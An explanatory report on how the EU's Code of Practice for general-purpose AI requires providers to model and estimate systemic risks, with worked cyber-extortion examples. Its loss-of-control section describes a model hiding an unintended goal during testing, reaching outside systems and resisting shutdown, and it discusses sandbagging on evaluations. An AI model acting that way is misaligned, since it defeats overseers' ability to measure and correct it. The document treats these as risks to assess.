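# Systemic risk modelling and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

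## What is the Code of Practice, and whom does its safety chapter bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help providers comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

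Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine experts led the three working groups behind the safety chapter, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs and Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. It came out more than two months after the original deadline, as Agence Europe noted in *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*, and 23 days before the legal duties behind it began to apply.

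### The duties in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* (the AI Act's list of definitions) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A very unlikely harm that would kill thousands of people may therefore be a larger risk than a minor harm that happens every week.

Systemic risk is a narrower category, covering risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the products that other companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown.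 Under that wording, a model could stop having high-impact capabilities without changing, because newer models had overtaken it.

The European Commission's *Article 51* also sets a numerical threshold, which is easier to check. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary additions and multiplications). The same article lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains.

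The fixed threshold can stop matching the moving definition, which worried the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter. They issued a statement alongside it, reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk obligations. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The number of providers may be smaller, since one company can train many models. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, consider measures other than computing power, and state publicly that it would enforce the obligations only for risks specific to the frontier.

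The figure of 15 providers is a drafting assumption, not a cap set by the Act. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. If the Commission leaves it there, a chapter designed for a few very large developers may eventually apply to other kinds of companies.

Article 55 sets four duties for the provider of such a model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. It must also keep the model and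 its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the wording. The European Commission has confirmed in its guidance that the duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. It sets no maximum probability and no ceiling on deaths or damage, and it does not use the word "acceptable", so a provider cannot tell from the article alone when it has mitigated enough. The safety chapter fills this gap by having the provider set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and apply them to each model.

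According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could begin to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### What a signature gives

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers, meaning that the authorities treat it as compliant with them unless something shows otherwise. The Act does not grant this presumption to signatories of the Code, although summaries of the Code often state that they have it. A provider that follows neither a code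 nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

The chapter's statement of objectives agrees with this reading. In it, Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* concludes that the Code does not provide legal certainty. The European Commission promises signatories "more legal certainty" than they would have if they proved compliance by other methods. Both can be right, since the Commission's claim is only a comparison.

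The practical advantage of signing is that the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Commission describes this approach as more predictable and less of an administrative burden. A signatory therefore knows the criteria in advance, while a company that does not sign has to propose its own and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, they made that finding under Article 56, the Act's provision on codes of practice, and the Code remains open to later evaluation and adaptation.

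A provider that signs therefore signals its intent to adhere to the chapter, but the chapter does not bind anyone in the way the Act does. The duties in Article 55 of the Act apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, and those are the duties the AI Office can enforce with fines.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

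xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, and so has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. Meta, which developed the Llama models, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, though absence alone does not show that a company refused.

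The safety chapter binds only those of the 22 signatories that have a model with systemic risk. A company without one can still sign the full Code, but the chapter requires nothing of it for now. The Commission's list does not show which signatories have such a model. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models covered by the obligations in July 2025.

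### From identification to reassessment

The core of the chapter is a four-step process that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. Under Measure 1.2, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, determines whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds mitigations and starts again.

Identification begins with a list of risks that could stem from the model. The provider draws on five broad types (risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole), studies the nature and sources of each risk, and keeps those that are systemic. Four risks go on the list whatever this search turns up. The chapter calls them the specified systemic risks:

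1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a malicious person to acquire.
2. Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
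4. Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

The CBRN and cyber entries refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, so the question is largely how much a model adds to what those actors can already do. A model lowers few barriers by repeating what is already in a textbook, but it may lower them a great deal if it guides an amateur through the steps where amateurs usually fail. For every risk on the list, the provider then writes risk scenarios, which describe how the harm might come about.

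Suppose a company has trained a model much better at practical virology than its predecessor. In the analysis step, its staff collect information that does not depend on this model, such as research literature and records of past incidents. They also run model evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. These might include question sets, attempts by specialists to extract dangerous help, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much the model improves people's performance at a task. The staff model the pathways from the new capability to an outbreak and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be. Once the model is on the market, monitoring supplies further evidence for the same analysis.

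The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria to determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may go ahead only if they all are. Otherwise it must apply mitigations, measures that reduce the risk. It might remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or give access only to vetted users. Security mitigations protect the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft or leaks.

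The provider then returns to risk identification rather than just repeating the test that the model failed, because a mitigation can change the evidence as well as the risk. The chapter gives the example of training on samples of undesirable behaviour, which may make future instances of that behaviour harder to detect. To limit the work, the provider may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

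A provider must repeat the sequence, even after release, when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or been involved in a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, defined for example by elapsed time or training compute.

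### The two documents

The provider records all this in two documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), is a standing account of how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. It contains the acceptance criteria and the reasons for them, the mitigations required at each level of risk, and estimates of when a model will pass the highest level that the provider's models have reached so far. The provider must have the Framework approved internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. It reviews the Framework at least every 12 months to check whether the processes are still adequate and whether it has followed them.

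The Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) usually deals with a single model. The provider describes the model, reports the results of its evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates, and justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies without delay an interim version that includes the justification.

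Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

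## How must a provider model the ways its AI could cause large-scale harm?

A provider has to work out how a harm could happen before it can estimate how likely it is. Four measures in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* cover this work: Measure 2.1 (identifying risks), Measure 2.2 (scenarios), Measure 3.1 (background information) and Measure 3.3 (risk modelling).

### From a list of risks to scenarios

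Under Measure 2.1, the most detailed of the four, the provider must compile a list of possible risks. To do so, it must consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information that the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel has published or given the provider. It then looks at the nature of each risk, for instance how fast the harm could unfold, whether it could trigger other harms, and whether anyone could reverse it. An appendix adds 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 features of the model or its surroundings. These include a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, power-seeking, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

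Apart from the four specified risks, the provider decides which risks are systemic. It must draw on the examples in the appendix, such as major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power, but it may conclude that none of these meets the definition of systemic risk for its model.

Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail, but sets no minimum number. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what providers of these models accept as best, so if the leading companies all wrote two short scenarios per risk, a newcomer could argue that two were enough. That argument is harder to make because signatories recognise in a recital that appropriate measures will often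 require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

The choice of scenarios also affects testing, because a provider's evaluations must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the malicious actors in the relevant scenario could. A provider that considers only amateurs may test less thoroughly than one that considers a professional gang. Scenarios also help determine whether a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which exempts it from independent external evaluation. One condition is that the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, so a provider that overlooks such a scenario could skip the external evaluation that might have revealed it.

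*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that giving providers wide discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human supervision.

Measure 3.1 gives similar freedom. The provider must search for information that does not depend on its model, and the search must be as broad and deep as is appropriate for the risk. The measure suggests research literature, incident records, analyses of competing models, forecasts, and interviews with experts or members of the public. For a cyber risk, incident records may show how often criminals succeed without AI, which the provider needs to know to see what its model adds. The provider must also use the information it finds when designing its evaluations.

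### Methods that could count as state of the art

The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. Under Measure 3.3, the provider must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, build on its scenarios, and consider the information it has gathered. The measure does not name a method. Since Measure 3.4 deals with probability and severity separately, a diagram with no numbers could meet the definition.

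*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling more strictly, as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Touzet and colleagues argue that both are necessary, because decisions about trade-offs require estimates and a comprehensive picture requires scenarios. They also distinguish risk modelling from threat modelling, the special case in which an adversary intends the harm. According to the Code's glossary, people often use the two terms interchangeably.

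Safety engineers in older industries such as nuclear power have long drawn pathways as trees. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Its branches meet at AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. An event tree runs forwards from a single event, such as an attacker obtaining a password, and branches wherever a defence might hold or fail.

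For independent causes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the gates work as follows:

- AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If an attacker has two independent routes into a network and each works half the time, the attacker gets in 75% of the time when either route is enough, but only 25% of the time when both are needed.

Trees are transparent and easy to calculate, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that trees deal poorly with feedback, uncertain values and shared causes. For example, both routes may depend on the same skill. An attacker who lacks it will probably fail at both, so the 75% figure would be too high.

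A Bayesian network can represent the shared skill directly. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. Skill has its own place in the diagram, with an arrow to each route, so new evidence about skill changes the probability of both. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a simple network leaves out feedback, such as ransom payments that finance the next attack. It also needs many more probabilities than a tree, often where data are scarce.

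Both kinds of diagram leave out pathways that nobody thought of. Modellers can add a "leak" term for unknown causes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that their models do not contain every pathway.

Cybersecurity analysts have long modelled attacks as chains of steps. The widely used MITRE ATT&CK catalogue groups attackers' methods under 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access, moving through the network and stealing data. Security teams already use these categories, so a chain built from them is easier to check against real attacks. A chain in which every step either succeeds or fails is still a simplification, because real attackers repeat steps, change their order and partly succeed.

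Several recent proposals are arguably at the forefront of risk modelling. Murray and colleagues place fragments of fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network. They also describe an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who measure how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) multiply three broad probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Chin (2025) maps causes without numbers.

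A provider could plausibly defend any of these as state of the art, and Measure 10.1 requires it to be able to justify its choice if the AI Office asks. The standard depends on what the field can currently do, and Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk modelling as still in its infancy. A provider may therefore use the best available method and still have a weak model of the risk.

A test score alone would hardly qualify as a risk model, though, because it includes no pathway to harm. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and they complain that most public attempts at risk estimation do little more than measure capabilities.

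### Nine cyber models and one invented example

The non-profit SaferAI, where most of the researchers behind the methodology work, has also applied it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept combinations that were historically common, realistic, distinct from one another and likely to worsen with AI.

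This example, with nine detailed models for one of the four specified risks, gives some idea of what an "appropriate" number might be. But choosing scenarios from history favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection could miss an AI agent that attacks a new kind of target with a new kind of weapon. They defend the choice for a 12-month horizon because they expect such attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk over that period.

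An invented example shows how such a model works. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that finds flaws in software much better than its predecessor did. Criminal groups use it to break into company networks, copy confidential files and encrypt the originals. They then demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. The expected damage in a year is the product of four quantities:

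number of groups × attempts per group × success rate per attempt × damage per success

The AI model could change each of them, and the provider would need different evidence for each.

| Step | How the AI model could change it | Evidence that would inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Less skilled criminals can attempt the attack | Uplift studies with people of limited skill; reports of new groups |
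| Attempts per group per year | Groups automate preparation and attack several companies at once | Tests of how much of an attack the model completes without help, and how fast |
| Success rate per attempt | The model finds flaws, writes attack code and helps the group move through the network | Hacking tasks on realistic software and simulated company networks |
| Damage per success | The model finds the most sensitive files and helps the group set a higher ransom | Tests on large sets of mock company files; records of past ransoms |

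To succeed, the group must get in, run its code, reach the valuable machines, copy the files and encrypt them. The provider estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each given that the previous one succeeded. If criminals already encrypt files reliably but often fail to get in, a model that helps with encryption raises the success rate only a little, while one that finds a way in may raise it a lot. A provider that tested only encryption would miss that larger increase.

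Murray and colleagues used two sets of tests for their own risk models. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. They found no suitable test for social engineering, in which attackers trick staff into giving them access, so they had to extrapolate from technical tasks. A provider can therefore use a chain to identify which evaluation is missing.

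In those nine models, none of the four quantities consistently drove the increase in risk. If that is right, a provider that looks only at whether its AI can complete an attack will miss part of the risk it adds. But most of the underlying estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

A provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about how finely to divide the chain of steps leading to harm. Smaller steps match individual tests better and show where a mitigation would help most. But they also require the modeller to assume particular routes, and Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack. The product of their estimates could then describe an incoherent attack. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when there are good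 data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it.

Multiplying the four quantities also treats them as more independent than they are. If more attempts succeed, more groups will probably join in, but Murray and colleagues have not yet measured this link. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files, but Murray and colleagues report that it increasingly just steals them. A provider whose chain still required encryption would underestimate that group's chance of success.

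SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities. A provider that wants credit for its safeguards has to add them to the chain, for example as a step in which the attackers get past the model's refusals and another in which they avoid having their account closed.

### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

Extortion suits this approach because criminals were extorting companies long before they had language models. The records are incomplete, though, since victims often keep quiet and failed attacks rarely become public. Biological attacks are much rarer, but Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on their rate.

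A provider cannot compare the risk of loss of control with a world before AI, because without the model there is nothing to lose control of. For the first quantity in the chain, the provider has to judge how often a model would have both the opportunity and the tendency to escape supervision, instead of counting criminal groups. In one possible scenario, a model pursues an unintended goal, hides this during testing, gains access to outside systems and resists being shut down. Experiments can show whether a model can take each step, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

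Test results may also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make the risk look smaller at every step that relies on test results, and in the cyber models. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such underestimation to outweigh every other value once modellers include it. A Bayesian network can represent sandbagging as a common cause behind all the test results, but someone still has to supply its probability. The problem is worse in a loss-of-control scenario, because sandbagging is also a step towards the harm.

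Some people have a motive to misuse the model for manipulation, as they do for cybercrime, but success is harder to define. A voter may not know why they changed their mind, whereas a company knows when a criminal has encrypted its files. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions also does not measure the effect on an election.

Murray and colleagues believe that their methodology extends to both risks, because each involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber offence. Their claim is plausible where someone uses a model to deceive one official before an important decision. It is less convincing for small changes in the beliefs of millions of people over several years, which resemble the diffuse, cascading risks that the method excludes. Measure 3.3 makes no exception for either risk, so a provider may have to settle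 for describing the pathway in words and stating its assumptions openly.

### What the Model Report must contain

Under Measure 7.3, the provider must include "a description of the results" of its risk modelling in the Model Report. It must also describe how it looked for risks beyond the four specified ones, and explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. It must show how the risk when mitigations are in place compares with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. In the extortion example, the provider could present the chain twice, with and without the safeguards.

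The measure requires the provider to submit any information relevant to understanding the results. It does not explicitly require the full tree or network, or the scenarios the provider rejected, but the AI Office could argue that it needs the diagram to understand the results. Smaller companies may give less detail. If a provider reports only that the risk of extortion has risen "moderately", the AI Office cannot tell whether the provider expects more criminal groups, more successful attacks or larger ransoms. The Office can then use Measure 10.1 to ask for the key decisions behind the assessment, which the provider must have kept track of.

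## How must a provider estimate the probability and severity of the harm?

Under Measure 3.4, a provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk it has identified. It cannot skip the estimate because the data are poor, but it has a lot of freedom in how to express it. The European Commission's text accepts a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The measure gives three examples:

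- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high"
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

None of these is semi-quantitative. A scale of words would probably qualify if each word stood for a fixed numerical range. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed such a scale, with bands that span orders of magnitude.

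### One risk in several formats

The extortion scenario shows what each format leaves out. Using invented numbers, suppose that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year and that each success causes EUR 2 million of damage. The new model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%.

- Without the model: 50 × 20 × 0.02 × EUR 2 million = EUR 40 million a year
- With the model: 50 × 20 × 0.03 × EUR 2 million = EUR 60 million a year

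The model therefore adds EUR 20 million of expected damage a year. A 1% yearly chance of a single EUR 2 billion loss, for instance from an attack on a payment system, also has an expected value of EUR 20 million a year. A provider could report the two risks like this:

| Format | Extra extortion | Rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "moderate" | "moderate" |
| Matrix in words | "probability: almost certain" × "impact: low" | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" |
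| Matrix in numbers | 95–100% × EUR 10–50 million | 0.5–2% × EUR 1–5 billion |
| Probability distribution | EUR 10–30 million in about nine years out of ten | Nothing in 99% of years, EUR 2 billion in 1% |

If the provider bases its score on expected damage, the two risks get the same score, even though they are very different for the people exposed to them. Companies can budget for the fairly steady loss from extortion, but a EUR 2 billion loss could bankrupt some of them. The chance of at least one such loss in ten years is almost 10%. Extortion could cause that much damage in a year only if all 1,000 attempts succeeded, which is practically impossible.

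A matrix with verbal ratings separates the two risks but may hide the model's effect. A provider that rates the total damage from extortion, instead of the increase caused by the model, could rate both EUR 40 million and EUR 60 million as "impact: low", even though the second is half as large again. Wide numerical bands have the same problem, since a band from EUR 10 million to EUR 100 million includes both totals, but the AI Office can at least see how wide the band is.

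A probability distribution keeps the most information. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that extortion costs more than EUR 50 million in a year rises from about 11% to about 80%. Murray and colleagues designed their method to support such claims about the probability that annual damage exceeds a given amount.

Even that 80% assumes the provider knows the success rate is 3%. If the true rate could be anything from 2% to 5%, the model adds between zero and EUR 60 million in expected damage a year. The effects of changes in several inputs also multiply. If the model attracts ten more groups and lets every group make 25 attempts instead of 20, expected damage rises to EUR 90 million, and a provider that measured only the success rate would underestimate it by EUR 30 million.

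### Where the inputs come from

No test of an AI model measures annual damage, so a provider has to turn test results into inputs such as the success rate. It can draw on records of past attacks, experiments with people, and expert judgement.

Records mainly help with the baseline, the level of risk without AI. One of SaferAI's nine cyber models deals with groups of about ten criminals who extort small and medium-sized companies, and even its baseline required a lot of judgement. Murray and colleagues assumed there were 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups, or 80, attacked companies of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. This left about ten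 groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

They then estimated how many attacks each group attempts a year in three ways: 150 from the number of attacks ten people could manage, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the assumption that a group needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. A published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 was little help because it implied about 500 attempts a day for every criminal. Murray and colleagues suspect that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan.

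For the success rate, they estimated the chance of success at each of ten steps, from breaking in to receiving the ransom. Multiplying the most likely values gives about 2%, close to the invented figure above.

A human uplift study could measure the AI model's effect more directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. But a study of whole attacks would need about 3,800 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

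A provider could do much better by studying one step of the attack. Murray and colleagues put the most likely baseline success rate for breaking in at 60%. If the AI model raised this to 90% and changed nothing else, the success rate of the whole attack would rise by half, from 2% to 3%. A study of that step would need only about 30 attempts in each group to detect the change. This is a practical reason to divide a scenario into steps, even for a provider that intends to report its estimate in words.

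Murray and colleagues point out that uplift studies are also expensive, can measure only models that already exist, and cannot realistically test the most capable state hackers. Volunteers in these studies may behave differently from criminals.

An uplift study of biological weapons would still leave most of the estimate to judgement. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti (2025) and Halstead and Righetti (2025) started from hypothetical test results and estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. In one example, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. An experiment could measure that increase, but not how many people with that ability would want to use it.

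Expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates, has to fill such gaps. In the extortion model, Murray and colleagues asked experts how much better criminals would do at a step if they had an AI that could solve a particular test task. The researchers had ranked the tasks by difficulty, so a provider can find the hardest task its model solves and look up the corresponding estimate.

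The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, the experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They then discussed their reasons at a workshop and answered again. Ten inputs with five test tasks each would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

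A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run drew a random value for every input from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times with different experts produced a distribution of expected annual damage. Drawing all the values in a run from one expert preserves patterns in that person's views, since an expert who expects many more groups may also expect larger losses.

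### How well the estimates worked

The results show that cyber risk can be quantified, but they give much less reason to trust the numbers. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should normally report a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 being a perfect correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were probably far too sure of themselves and others too cautious. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, which the expert seems to have ignored.

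The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The average of the combined distribution was higher than the range containing the middle half of its values, so a few very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected damage. A provider that reported only the most typical value would have omitted those possibilities.

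Murray and colleagues got uplift estimates from human experts for one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. In the extortion scenario, where they used both methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in places more than ten times as large. An automated estimate may therefore seriously understate the risk, although neither group's answers are known to be correct.

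With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven scenarios but fell below it for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead these attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, a flaw that lowered the average. A provider that took the lower estimates at face value might have claimed that its model made espionage less harmful.

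The method is also weak on rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues asked for uncertainty around average values, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to estimate extreme events intuitively. They suspect that a few catastrophic attacks contribute much of the expected damage and suggest modelling these separately. A provider that doesn't do this could use the method carefully and still miss the EUR 2 billion loss in the table.

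Measure 3.4 asks for an estimate of the systemic risk as a whole. Adding up scenarios is a further difficulty, because some losses could appear in more than one of the nine models. For example, the scenario about thieves who sell stolen passwords includes the damage from the buyers' ransomware attacks. A provider that also modelled ransomware attacks with bought passwords would have to avoid counting that damage twice.

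### What the Code requires of the tests

An estimate can be no better than the evaluations behind it, and the chapter describes the evaluations in more detail than the estimate. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour they did not predict. For example, they might find a new way into a company's network that is missing from the pathways in the risk model.

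Appendix 3.1 sets three scientific standards:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. The provider can show this with a large enough sample, or by checking that the answers were not in the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

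External validity matters most when a provider converts a score into a risk estimate. A model may solve puzzles from hacking competitions but fail in a company network where staff notice the intrusion and respond. The glossary suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world. This helps the AI Office understand these differences, but the provider still has to judge how much they change the success rate.

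Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation in another sense, which is drawing out everything a model can do. A model with poor instructions, few tools or little computing time may do much worse in a test than it would for a determined user. The provider must use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid this and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It must also give the model tools like those it will have in expected use. In the extortion example, the model might appear in a weak test to raise the chance of breaking in from 60% to only 70%, when the true figure is 90%. The provider would then report about EUR 7 million of extra damage a year instead of EUR 20 million.

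Testers need technical skill, knowledge of the risk, and enough time, computing power and access. Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of capability.

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators, with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, must also test the model. A provider is exempt if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Otherwise, it is excused only if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

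This requirement covers only evaluations. An external tester might confirm that the model can break into 90% of test networks, while the provider alone judges how many criminal groups will use it and how much damage they will do. Those judgements can change the risk estimate as much as the test result can, but the appendix does not require anyone outside the company to review them.

### False precision

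When inputs are this uncertain, a single figure can seem more accurate than it is. "EUR 60 million a year" sounds like a measurement, even if it depends on nine people's guesses about criminals who cannot be counted. Readers may repeat the figure without its range, and managers may treat EUR 59 million as safe and EUR 61 million as unsafe when the method is too imprecise to distinguish them. A number may also make a risk model seem complete when it leaves out whole types of attack.

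Murray and colleagues reply that numbers make it easier to find mistakes. Almost any outcome could fit a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a provider predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing changes, its staff know to review the estimate. Two experts who both say "moderate" may disagree by a factor of ten without noticing. When they write down the number of groups, attempts and successes, they can see which assumption they disagree on.

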